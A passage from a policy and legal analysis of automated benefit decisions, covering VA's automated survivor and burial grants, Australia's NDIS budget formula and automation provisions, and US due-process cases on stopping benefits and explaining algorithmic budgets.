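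VA defended having separate checklists by saying that those for employees are "designed to identify human variance that does not exist" in automated work. But because fixed rules are applied consistently, this defect should have been easier to find. Anyone who compared a single automated decision with the law would probably have noticed it. Checking the software's results is still useful for finding mistakes that affect only a few claims, like the confusion over hypertension.

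VA planned to move to a new platform in April 2026 and correct the letters by the end of October. VA OIG accepted in July that VA had revised the checklist, but in August its recommendation to fix the decisions and letters was still open.

### What VA told Congress

Congress had taken a position on this kind of automation in the *Honoring our PACT Act of 2022*, the law that expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. It required VA to submit a plan for modernising its computer systems and to describe how it intended to incorporate nine principles. One was that automation of any claims analysis or determination "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation". Another was that employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims and grant benefits. Others included protecting claimants' due process rights and not using automation to reduce VA's workforce.

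The second of these principles concerns grants, which VA had automated for survivors. Congress asked for people to approve claims as well as refuse them, whereas many proposals for human involvement concentrate on refusals because refusals hurt claimants.

In March 2023 VA sent its plan, *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023). A table in the plan links the two principles about human decisions to sections that mostly describe tools for employees. In one of those sections, software proposes a decision and "The claims processor then reviews the information". Elsewhere the plan presents automatic burial payments as a success, with more than 19,700 made within a day of VA learning of a death. It lists "Pension Automation", the system that grants survivors' claims, among dozens of systems due for an upgrade. The inspectors concluded that neither the plan nor a December 2024 supplement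 disclosed that software was granting monthly survivors' compensation with no person involved.

VA's lawyers had considered the question a week before the law passed. They advised that the principles were "aspirational and permissive", because Congress had written "should" rather than "must", and that VA could keep paying certain survivors automatically. The law's history supports their reading. The principles came from a House bill, the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act* (2022), whose stated purpose was also to make VA submit a plan. VA added that in 2016 Congress had written into law VA's practice of paying some survivors who had never filed a claim.

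The lawyers' reading makes it hard to argue that the automated grants are unlawful. But it does not excuse leaving them out of the plan, because under that reading VA's one firm duty was to describe how it would incorporate the principles. If VA had written that software alone granted some survivors' claims, and why it thought this acceptable, Congress could have objected or agreed. The inspectors recommended only that VA consult its lawyers again and correct the plan if necessary. They closed that recommendation in July 2026, but this does not settle whether the plan complied with the law.

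### Leaving refusals to people

Some states and health insurers also let software approve a doctor's request for treatment without human review, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). The report is by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Interviewees told MACPAC that a person reviewed every denial. One vendor reported a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases.

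The argument for this design is that most of the software's mistakes fall on the government, which can bear them better than claimants can. If the software wrongly grants a claim, the government loses money. If it wrongly fails to grant one, the claimant has to wait for an employee, who can still approve it. An agency that considers wrongful denials much worse than wrongful grants therefore has good reason to automate only the grants. Doing so also saves much of the staff time that full automation would, because the claims that fixed rules can grant are often the simplest.

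The protection depends on what counts as a refusal. If a doctor requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves eight, the decision is recorded as an approval even though the patient has lost 12 sessions. MACPAC recommends that a person with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the doctor requested. By that standard, VA's software has partially refused claims with no person involved whenever it has set a survivor's start date too late or left out a caregiver's allowance.

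Software that grants a claim can also refuse part of it, as VA's automated burial benefits show. The software can pay towards a funeral and a grave, but it cannot check the itemised bills needed to reimburse the cost of transporting the body, so it should send that part of the claim to an employee. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) examined 150 claims from eligible people whose files contained a funeral bill. The software had handled about 90 per cent of the funeral allowances and 95 per cent of the grave allowances correctly, but had mishandled transport in an estimated 79 per cent of claims.

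In about 4,000 of the 12,500 claims the sample represented, the software itself refused the transport costs, but VA later corrected the decisions and paid. In another 1,300 or so, VA never paid, which cost survivors an average of about $570 each. About 4,700 letters did not mention a decision on transport. A son who received money for the funeral and a letter confirming it might reasonably have thought that VA had dealt with his whole claim.

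Part of the cause was a law that widened eligibility for transport costs from January 2023, which Congress had passed two years earlier. VA did not realise how far the change went until its lawyers pointed it out that March, and it updated the software in August. An employee who had read the new law could have applied it at once, but the software kept applying the old rules to every claim until the update. VA reviewed about 5,600 claims from those months for payments it might have wrongly refused.

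### The costs of a wrongful grant

A wrongful grant can hurt the person who receives it. At a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing, published as *Waste & Delays* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman said VA had overpaid at least $5.1 billion in compensation and pensions over four years. Many overpayments are unrelated to automation, such as those that occur when VA is slow to record a divorce. But overpayments can become debts, and another member described veterans who were confused, angry and even suicidal after learning they owed money.

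Survivors whom the software paid by mistake are less likely to face a debt. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer, told WFDD that VA does not usually reclaim money when the mistake was its own. But it may propose to stop future payments, and the survivor then has limited time to ask for a hearing. A widow who signed a lease relying on the monthly payment could lose her home when the payments stop. In the threshold formula, *G*, the loss from a wrongful grant, should include that harm as well as the public money.

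She has little reason to complain, like a pilot licensed by mistake, so VA has to find the error itself. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, a group that helps veterans with claims, supports rules-based automation but told Nieberg that he expects people to become complacent about it. He pointed out that if software decides 2,000 claims a day where a person could decide 100, VA will need more people to check the decisions.

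### Who still has to wait

Automating grants also divides claimants into those who hear within days and those who join a queue. Some people in the queue have strong claims. In November 2024, VA's burial system could send a claim to staff for any of 98 reasons, including missing data. A survivor whose husband's death certificate is hard to read may qualify as clearly as a neighbour whose claim is granted automatically, but wait months longer.

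Whether she waits longer than she would have without automation depends on staffing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 600 simple claims a month, each needing one hour of work, and 400 difficult ones needing four hours each, and has enough staff for all 2,200 hours. If software takes over the simple claims, 1,600 hours of work remain, and the office can decide difficult claims faster than before. But if managers cut staff by 60 per cent because software now handles 60 per cent of claims, only 880 hours of staff time are available for that work. The queue then grows every month, though the average waiting time may still look good because most claimants get an answer within days. The PACT Act principle against using automation to reduce the workforce would protect people with difficult claims as well as VA's employees.

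### Facts that outlast the claim

To grant a survivor's claim, the software has to find, among other things, that the veteran's service qualified and that it led to his death. VA may rely on those findings again. A grant of monthly compensation also qualifies the family for the burial allowance for service-connected deaths, which is up to $2,000. In the case of pulmonary hypertension, an official handling a later claim from the same family could not reject the link to military service just because she doubted it. She would have to show a clear and unmistakable error.

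A wrong fact can also harm someone who has not made a claim. When VA records a veteran's death, it can pay a burial allowance, but it also stops the veteran's compensation. In an earlier audit of automatic burial payments, VA OIG found that VA had stopped the monthly disability payments of 68 living veterans, worth $190,267 in all, because it had recorded them as dead.

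## Letting software exercise discretion

VA's software pays a survivor only when fixed rules settle her claim. An Australian law goes further, and since August 2026 has allowed the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) to use software for some decisions that involve discretion. In April 2027 the agency will also start using a formula to set disabled people's support budgets. The law deals with the software and the formula separately, and the formula is likely to matter more to people in the scheme.

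### How planners set a budget

The NDIS pays for help that people with a permanent and significant disability need, such as a support worker's hours, therapy or changes to a bathroom. It has about 750,000 participants and costs more than A$50 billion a year. Each participant has a plan with a budget, and participants or their providers claim payments from it.

Under the older method, which applies to each participant until they move to the new one, a planner at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary". She considers factors such as whether a support is good value, whether it works and how much help the family gives. According to SBS, participants have largely relied on reports from health professionals to make their case. Suppose an occupational therapist writes that Maria, an imaginary participant with multiple sclerosis, needs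 18 hours of help a week at home. The planner can approve 18 hours, or approve only 15 because Maria's sister visits at weekends.

Planners already used software to support their decisions. One tool drafted a "typical support package", which the planner could change. According to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, supporters thought this gave people of similar age, disability and function similar budgets while keeping some human oversight. Critics replied that families saw only the results, which looked to them like arbitrary cuts.

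### From an interview to a budget

Parliament changed the law in 2024 to allow a different method, which the government calls new framework planning. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, explains how it should work. Adults will move to it in stages between April 2027 and December 2030.

An NDIA assessor first interviews the participant about her daily life, using a modified version of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. In each of 12 areas, such as self-care, mobility and communication, the assessor records how often she needs support and how much. A second questionnaire covers circumstances such as where she lives and what help her relatives give. Some participants also need one or more of 23 further assessments, for things like home modifications. These assessments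 mostly draw on reports from health professionals. The assessor checks the information with the participant and writes a report.

The agency then applies the "budget method", a set of rules for converting the report into a funding amount. The rules divide support into 18 categories and calculate funding for them in different ways. Complex home modifications need quotes, funding for help at home depends on the estimated hours and their cost, and other categories may have set funding levels. The government wants to let most participants spend more of the total as they choose.

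In August the department had not yet published the calculations, which it promised for later in the year after more testing. Suppose, for illustration, that the method provides 14 hours of help a week for people whose answers put them at level 3 and 21 hours for people at level 4, at A$70 an hour. Level 3 is then worth A$50,960 a year and level 4 A$76,440. No set of answers would give Maria 18 hours, and if hers put her at level 3, she would receive A$14,560 a year less than 18 hours would cost.

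The 2026 law allows such a gap. The Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), in which the government explains the law clause by clause, confirms that the formula may provide more or less than a support costs and may cap funding for a type of support. Maria could cover the shortfall from another part of her flexible budget if she had money to spare there.

### Whether an official can change it

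In November 2025 NDIA managers briefed several hundred staff in Queensland on the new method, as Lyons (2025) reported for Guardian Australia in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*. One director told staff that the budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate, the official who approves the plan, could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for a new one, but could not change the amount.

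An NDIA spokesperson replied that "It is not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. The agency also promised in *a new way of planning* that "Plans will always be approved by real people who are trained NDIS staff." The briefing and the promise can both be true, because an official who can only accept a budget or order another assessment still approves every plan. However, she cannot decide that Maria needs 18 hours.

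The August consultation paper is consistent with the briefing. In it, the delegate checks that the assessment report is complete and follows the rules, then reviews the budget and approves the plan. It mentions no power to adjust the result. In *AI in the NDIS*, an article for a disability newsletter, Barrett thought the whole debate depended on one question, "Can a human being change the number?", and that the agency had not answered it satisfactorily.

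Under the government's last amendments, the NDIA's chief executive may use judgement to reduce a budget the agency has already calculated if the participant has received compensation, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The department calls this a very narrow power. The amendments contain no equivalent general power to raise a new budget that an official considers too low.

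A participant who disagrees with her plan can ask the agency to review it and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), both will check whether the delegate applied the rules correctly. She cannot appeal against the assessment on its own, but she can ask for a replacement, which may raise or lower her assessed needs. Maria would therefore have to show that the assessor recorded her needs wrongly. Arguing that 14 hours is too little for someone at level 3 would not help her, because the rules set that figure.

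Under the older method, a second look at someone's circumstances on appeal often changes the result. Lyons reported that participants brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal in the year to June 2025, up 76 per cent, and that the agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 73 per cent is not an error rate for all plans. Managers told staff that the tribunal would no longer be able to amend a plan itself and could only order the NDIA to assess the person again. The 2026 law is slightly more flexible, because it also allows a consultant engaged by the agency, or someone else named in the rules, to carry out an assessment.

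Australia's aged-care system had a similar assessment tool, and assessors had to accept its output. The day after the Guardian's report, the independent MP Andrew Wilkie warned that participants and workers were telling his office about such changes going wrong in aged care. In *A statement on NDIS plan automation*, Wilkie (2025) urged the government to learn from that experience. People asked for reviews of their aged-care results, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated. When assessors have to accept a tool's output, they cannot correct a result that is plainly wrong, so the person being assessed must find the energy to challenge it. We cannot tell from complaints how often a tool is wrong.

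### What the 2026 Act lets software decide

Parliament passed the amending Act on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The automation provisions took effect a week later. None of the final Senate amendments that the department lists concerned these provisions, so the revised memorandum is a good guide to what became law.

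The Act allows the chief executive to arrange, in writing, for software to take "administrative action" under certain provisions. That includes making a decision or part of one, refusing to make one and sending a notice. The law treats the action as the chief executive's own. Australia's main social security law has contained a similar rule for years. Such rules matter because of cases like *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in which a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel some of the interest on his debt. Two of the three appeal judges held that there had been no decision to cancel it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

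The Act lists four provisions that software may apply, one on how older plans group supports and three on payments. The NDIA's software may, for example, reject a claim that arrives too late or would take spending over the plan's limit. VA's software for survivors instead sends an employee any claim it cannot grant.

The minister can add other provisions through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. If a provision involves discretion, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. According to the memorandum, the government is considering whether software should check applicants' age and residency. It chose not to list the provisions on needs assessments and budgets because it had not settled how large a role a computer should have. Software may still do the budget calculations, since a program that only assists an official needs no special legal permission.

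The Act also covers "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is in order. Before software can make one, the chief executive must write a "standard operating procedure instrument" that sets out particular circumstances and the result that must always follow from them. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to establish, and any case that does not fit goes to a person. In the government's example, software could approve a routine claim for cheap equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and is consistent with the participant's plan.

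The chief executive must publish a proposed instrument on the agency's website seven days before making it. The government added this requirement after critics asked for more transparency. A week gives a disability organisation little time to explain a decision tree to its members and collect their views, and the memorandum mentions no duty to invite comments or answer them. The finished instrument goes on a public register, but Parliament cannot disallow it, although it can disallow the minister's additions.

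If the chief executive is satisfied that the software's decision was not "correct or preferable", he or she may substitute another and backdate it to the day of the original, which is useful for restoring money that a participant should have received. However, the Act forbids the chief executive to delegate any of the powers relating to automation, and on a literal reading that includes substitution. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, while a chief executive who spent eight hours a day on substitutions, at a minute each, could make 480.

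A participant can complain about an automated decision, but the memorandum describes no right to demand a substitution. She keeps her existing rights of review, but automation does not give her a review on the merits if the law gave her none when an official made the decision.

The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that software does only what the law allows. Failing to take those steps does not make the software's decisions invalid, although a court can still find them invalid for other reasons. The government argues that without this rule, participants could face doubt over thousands of payments a day. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated decisions that the chief executive found wrong or replaced, but the Act does not require it to give their number, so a report could list "claims rejected as late" without stating how many there were.

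### What the NDIA has automated so far

The agency was paying claims by computer before the Act. In a 2024 case, Justice Horan of the Federal Court noted that an automated online portal ordinarily processed payments within two or three days. The government says it wanted to give this practice express legal authority. The practical case for automation is strong, because spending even one minute on each of 660,000 claims a day would take 11,000 hours, the daily work of nearly 1,500 full-time staff.

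By early December 2026 the NDIA did not appear to have published a standard operating procedure instrument, and the minister did not appear to have added any provisions. Until an instrument exists, the new power cannot cover even the check that a payment claim arrived on time. The law requires the chief executive to be "satisfied" that a claim meets the requirements, and the memorandum treats this as an evaluative determination even when the only question is whether the claim was on time.

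No participant should receive a budget under the new method before April 2027. The agency is still testing it, and abilityNEWS reports that it plans more than 10,000 test assessments first. Some budgets are already shrinking because the government is halving allocations for social, civic and community participation from October 2026, as plans come up for renewal or reassessment. Participants who lose money this year are losing it because of that cut, which is unrelated to I-CAN.

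### Consistency, speed and cost

The government's best argument for the formula is consistency. Under the older method, two planners could read the same therapist's report and fund different hours, and a family that could afford a more persuasive report had an advantage. The NDIA says the new method will spare participants the time and expense of collecting medical evidence. Maria could also use a published formula to see why she received 14 hours, which might be unclear if a planner had relied on private judgement.

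The formula cannot remove differences between assessors. If one assessor's scores put Maria at level 3 and another's put her at level 4, the formula produces budgets that differ by A$25,480 a year. The NDIA could measure these differences during its trial by having two assessors interview the same participants separately and comparing the resulting budgets. It would need to publish how far apart the budgets were, because large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

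Speed is a strong argument for automating payments but not for using the formula, because the NDIA expects its staff to spend more time with participants under the new method than they do now.

Cost is a more important motive. In January 2026 Australia's federal, state and territory leaders agreed to cut the scheme's annual cost growth to 5 to 6 per cent or lower. The government forecasts that the wider package of changes will save A$37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). The law requires the minister to consider the scheme's financial sustainability as well as its principles when making the budget method.

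A formula makes spending easier to control. In the invented example, cutting level 3 from 14 hours to 13 would save A$3,640 per person each year. If 100,000 people were at that level, one change to the rules would save A$364 million a year. Under the older method, the government would have had to persuade thousands of planners to be less generous. An elected government is entitled to limit its spending, but the formula's result would then reflect what the government is willing to pay as well as what participants need.

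The government plans to publish drafts of the rules for comment, a more open process than most of the American systems described earlier have had. But the rules may refer to NDIA documents, including price lists, questionnaires and manuals, that the agency can update without amending the rules. If the agency issued a new manual under which assessors counted help as "daily" only when someone needs it seven days a week, many budgets could fall while the published formula stayed the same.

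### What critics object to

Critics wrote many of their submissions before the final amendments. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry in May that the bill would let the chief executive automate a broad range of decisions. It did not oppose automation as such. A later requirement to publish instruments in advance partly met the demand for transparency, but the Act still allows the minister to extend automation to provisions that Parliament did not list.

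Disability organisations were more worried about budgets. In a joint statement, PWDA's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, they asked the agency to disclose where it would use automation, what data it relied on and how far a person could intervene. They also wanted participants to be able to challenge a budget meaningfully. The promised drafts could meet the demand for disclosure, but publishing the formula won't make challenges meaningful if reviewers can only check that officials followed it.

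Another objection, raised in March by the autism organisation Amaze (2026), was that nobody had yet tested the assessment tool's validity with autistic people. An autistic man might be able to cook and wash but do neither unless someone prompts him, and an interviewer could easily record that he needs no help. In August the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules* (2026), the government's response to consultation feedback, reported that testing and validation with participants and the University of Melbourne were under way. In September Weisenberger (2026) complained in *I-CANnot*, an article on an opinionated news site, that the algorithm still lacked validation.

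Supporters point out that the disability sector has used I-CAN for over 20 years. That is some evidence that the interview is a reasonable way to record needs, although the NDIA is using a modified version, but it is not evidence that the budgets are right. According to the memorandum, the core tool identifies needs without reference to what the NDIS funds, so the budget method has to translate those needs into funded support. Even if a study showed that I-CAN measures Maria's needs perfectly, it could leave open whether 14 hours of help would meet them.

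Georgia van Toorn, a political sociologist at UNSW Sydney, predicted that the changes would lead to a repeat of Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that used automation to raise welfare debts. The comparison is a fair warning about scale, but Parliament has expressly authorised the NDIS budget method.

### Whether a fixed rule can exercise discretion

Officials have discretion only where the rules allow more than one answer. A standard operating procedure instrument therefore leaves no discretion, because the same listed circumstances must always produce the same result. The government accepts much of this. The memorandum introduces the provisions as covering decisions "where discretion is exercised", but later says that instruments would leave "truly discretionary" circumstances to people.

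An ordinary case may contain an unusual fact. Suppose an instrument requires software to refuse a second shower chair within 12 months of the first, and a flood destroys Maria's chair. Her request for another matches every listed circumstance, so the software refuses it, though almost any official who knew about the flood would approve it. The rule that unusual cases go to a person does not help her, because nothing on the list marks her case as unusual.

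Let *x* be the circumstances on the list, *z* everything else about the case, and *d*(*x*, *z*) the decision a careful official would make. Software that uses only *x* can match her decisions in every case only if *d* does not depend on *z*, in which case she has nothing left to weigh once she knows *x*. If *d* does depend on *z*, as it does with the flood, the software has replaced her discretion with a rule. Applying a fixed rule therefore never involves exercising discretion in an individual case. At most, the chief executive exercises it once, in advance, for everyone the rule will cover.

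Australian courts have long been suspicious of officials who apply fixed rules without permission. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), a government department had a policy of refusing unemployment benefit to school leavers until the summer holidays ended. The High Court held that officials had to consider whether each applicant met the test in the Act and could not let the policy settle the matter. The NDIS Act lets the chief executive write fixed rules, so the legal objection is weaker now. But a fixed rule like the department's would still deny benefit to a school leaver who was genuinely looking for work in December.

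One advantage of deciding in advance is that people can criticise an instrument on a public register before it affects them. Human officials also use rules of thumb, especially when they have hundreds of claims to get through, but they seldom write them down. An official can, however, change her mind when Maria telephones about the flood. The Act does not limit instruments to approvals, and the government's own illustration includes circumstances in which the answer is always no. Like VA with survivors' claims, the chief executive could let software only approve claims and send every other case to a person, except where the law leaves no choice.

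A language model could read Maria's letter about the flood and take it into account, which is closer to what an official does. The Act does not appear to let a model weigh such facts freely, because the instrument must fix the result beforehand. But a model might establish whether the listed circumstances exist, since the Act's test is whether a program can ascertain them. Ten years ago no program could have answered "can she shower safely alone?" from a therapist's letter. A current model will give an answer, right or wrong, so a future chief executive might treat the question as objective. A safer test would be whether careful people who read the same letter nearly always agree on the answer.

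None of these provisions protects Maria's budget. She loses the chance of 18 hours because the law requires the agency to apply the budget method, and a delegate calculating by hand would have to reach the same figure. Because the Act does not list the budget provisions, the rules on publishing instruments and substituting decisions do not apply to them. If the minister later added the budget provisions to the list, the chief executive could correct a miscalculation but would still have to follow the formula.

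The government could restore some discretion by letting delegates depart from the formula in exceptional cases and record why, much as the Federal Air Surgeon can certify a pilot who fails the medical standards. Exceptions would cost money and make budgets less consistent, but they would also show where the formula was going wrong. If delegates raised the hours for a third of the people at level 3, the government would have good reason to think 14 hours was too few.

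## When the law requires notice, reasons and a person

Australia's parliament could limit reviewers to checking whether officials had applied the NDIS formula correctly, partly because the Australian constitution has no due process clause. American agencies have less freedom because the US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process, and courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property. Two Supreme Court decisions, from 1970 and 1976, still largely determine what an agency must do before it stops a benefit.

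### A hearing before welfare stops

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that a family still qualified for welfare discussed it with them and could then recommend stopping their payments. If a supervisor agreed, the city sent the family a letter giving its reasons. The family had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once, and the family could get a full hearing only afterwards.

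In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a family must have a hearing before its welfare benefits are stopped. The Court accepted New York City's letter and caseworker interview as notice, because they told families the legal and factual grounds for the city's doubts. But recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision. Many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and recipients cannot adapt a written statement to the points the official turns out to doubt.

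At the hearing, a recipient must be able to give evidence in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer if she can find one. The official must be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review. He must state his reasons and the evidence he relied on, but need not write a full opinion.

The Court's main concern was that a family wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while it waits. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and that weighing interests in this way gave no basis for predicting how the next case would be decided.

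### No prior hearing for disability benefits

The next case had the opposite result. George Eldridge had drawn Social Security disability benefits since 1968, originally for anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him why it thought he had recovered. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strain, and that the agency already had enough evidence. It stopped his benefits, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

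The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the agency reprinted as the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). The Court weighed three factors that judges still use:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much another safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

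On the first, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, and that Eldridge would get back pay if he won. It acknowledged that he might wait more than a year. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had already lost their home to foreclosure.

On the second, the Court thought that doctors' reports could be judged more reliably on paper than the disputed personal facts in many welfare cases. Before benefits stopped, the agency also had to give its reasons, summarise the evidence, let the claimant see the file and consider a written reply. On the third, the Court expected that almost everyone would ask for a prior hearing if payments continued until it took place, and that the cost might leave less money for other claimants.

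Both cases concern people who were already receiving a benefit. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, although a federal appeals court extended it to Medicaid applicants in 2004.

### Applying the three factors to software

Suppose the warehouse worker won his claim and has drawn benefits for three years. The SSA's software then processes his latest records, estimates a 20 per cent chance that he is still disabled and stops his payments. He can have a hearing afterwards.

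His interest is the same as Eldridge's, whether a person or a program makes the decision. At the SSA's latest average times for new claims, a reconsideration and a hearing would take him 525 days. Congress has since changed the law so that someone whose benefits the SSA stops on medical grounds can usually keep receiving them until the hearing decision if he asks promptly, though he may have to repay the money if he loses.

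The government's interest favours the agency, but by less than it may seem. Prior hearings would cost more if cheap software let the SSA review many more people, though the savings on reviewing files could pay for some of them.

The result therefore depends mostly on the second factor. In 1976 the Court thought a hearing would add little because Eldridge had already seen the agency's reasons and could answer them. If the SSA sent the worker only a score of 20 per cent, he would have no reasons to answer, and the agency would be relying on *Mathews* without the safeguards that had persuaded the Court. The software would matter much less to the constitutional question if the SSA first sent him a letter naming the new medical findings, opened his file to him and had someone read his reply.

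### The argument from measured error rates

Coglianese and Lehr assess the second factor by measuring error rates. Developers can run a model on past cases it has not seen and count its mistakes before anyone's benefits depend on it. Coglianese and Lehr argue that courts should usually accept an algorithm if they have accepted a human procedure with a similar error rate.

Error rates from earlier cases give agencies only rough guidance. Courts accepted rates below 1 per cent, and one accepted 4.4 per cent in a dispute over orders to clean up hazardous waste. Courts objected to rates of about 50 and 75 per cent. There is little pattern between these extremes. One court called a risk of nearly 19 per cent "slight", while a dissenting judge in another case called 30 per cent very high.

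Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an agency could pause after the algorithm's decision before stopping payments. People could ask for a hearing during the pause, and the agency could compare the algorithm's error rate in testing with the share of its decisions that hearings reversed. They concede that *Goldberg* might still rule out such a system for state welfare.

This argument relies too heavily on *Mathews*. It takes 3.3 per cent as the error rate in that case, but the parties' figures ran from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, and the Court called them relevant but "certainly not controlling". The lowest and highest figures can describe the same system. If an agency stops 1,000 people's disability benefits, 56 of them appeal and 33 win, then 3.3 per cent of all its decisions are reversed, and about 59 per cent of those appealed. Neither percentage measures how many of the 944 people who do not appeal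 are still disabled.

Testing an algorithm on old files avoids that gap, but if the test counts officials' past decisions as correct, a model that matches all of them, including the mistakes, will have an error rate of zero.

A low average error rate can also hide a group for whom the system is often wrong. Suppose the SSA's software reviews 10,000 people and is wrong about 400 of them, or 4 per cent. Among the 9,800 with common conditions, it is wrong about 294, or 3 per cent. Among the other 200, who have a rare disease that comes and goes, it is wrong about 106, or 53 per cent, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

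Supporters of the error-rate argument can reply that the Court in *Mathews* considered cases in general, not rare exceptions. But it was choosing a procedure for everyone, and that procedure let each person reply in writing, so someone with an unusual disease could explain why his case was different. Although an average error rate is a reasonable guide to how much procedure a programme needs, it is a poor reason to remove the step where people can show that they are exceptions.

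### Idaho's unexplained budgets

A federal court in Idaho dealt with these questions in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community with Medicaid-funded support. Idaho sets each person a yearly budget. An assessor visits, fills in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and enters the answers into a computer. The software starts from a fixed amount, then adds or subtracts money for each answer. In one woman's case it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes.

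When Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, it sent them notices with the assessment and the calculation attached, but this paperwork explained little. According to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that a later version of the notice told people only that several factors might have affected their budgets, without identifying the ones that had. A woman whose budget fell could not tell whether the assessor thought she had learned to dress herself or had ticked the wrong box by mistake.

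The judge examined the formula itself in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had built the tool from only 733 of the 3,512 people's records it began with, about a fifth. Many of the other records had errors or gaps, including an error that gave one participant a budget of $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the tool set an inadequate budget for 10 to 15 per cent of people, but the state had never checked the actual number.

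Idaho replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics". A person who needs $50,000 of care and has a budget of $40,000 gains nothing if her neighbour leaves $10,000 unspent. He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process.

The appeal process could not make up for these faults. Idaho had once let a person reconsider the tool's figure, and 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets rose, but the state then abolished this safeguard. That share is high, although, like the share of NDIS appeals that succeed, it is not an error rate for the whole programme. Under the later process, a manager could raise a budget only if someone's "health and safety" required it. No regulation defined that phrase, and people she refused were not told why. Hearing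 officers, like Australia's tribunal under the new NDIS rules, could not set a different amount.

People could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and wanted it kept confidential. A difference of a few points in the booklet could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not specifically pay anyone to help them appeal.

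The court ordered Idaho to plan how it would test and improve the tool, define "health and safety", let people use the relevant parts of the booklet, and find each of them a suitable representative before confirming a cut. It did not ban the formula or require perfection, and it rejected the claim that limiting the budgets was discriminatory in itself. In June, the court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) confirmed a right to inspect and copy information, other than the booklet, about how the state set budgets.

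Ten years later, the remedy seems to be progressing more slowly than the lawsuit did. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the civil liberties group that helped bring the case, says the state still has no fair replacement and notes that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The group represents one side, but the appointment suggests the judge was not satisfied either.

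### What a useful reason contains

Idaho's formula was simple enough to explain. It can be written as *B* = *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where *B* is the budget, *c* is the starting amount, each *x* is an answer on the form and each *w* is the money attached to that answer. If nothing but the answers has changed since last year, the change in the budget is the sum of each *w* multiplied by the change in its *x*. A notice could state that $4,000 of a $6,000 cut came from the answer about dressing and $2,000 from the answer about meals. It should also give the assessor's evidence for each new answer, so that the person can dispute the answers as well as the arithmetic.

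A learned model's decision may not divide into a separate amount for each fact. For example, a model might cut a person's budget by $6,000 only if she has both moved in with relatives and learned to dress herself. It would not make sense for the notice to attribute $3,000 to each change, because disproving either one would restore the full $6,000. It would be more helpful to tell her that the cut depends on both facts and that she needs to disprove only one.

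In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron gives a similar example of why the cause of an error matters. She imagines a woman in Colorado who is staying temporarily with her sister and applies for food stamps. Federal law can still count her as homeless, but the state's computer system classifies her as not homeless. A caseworker may have misunderstood how long she was staying, or a programmer may have coded the rule wrongly. The system also included a question about whether applicants were "beggars", which no federal or state policy required, and her answer might have affected the result. A letter from her sister would correct the first mistake but not the other two.

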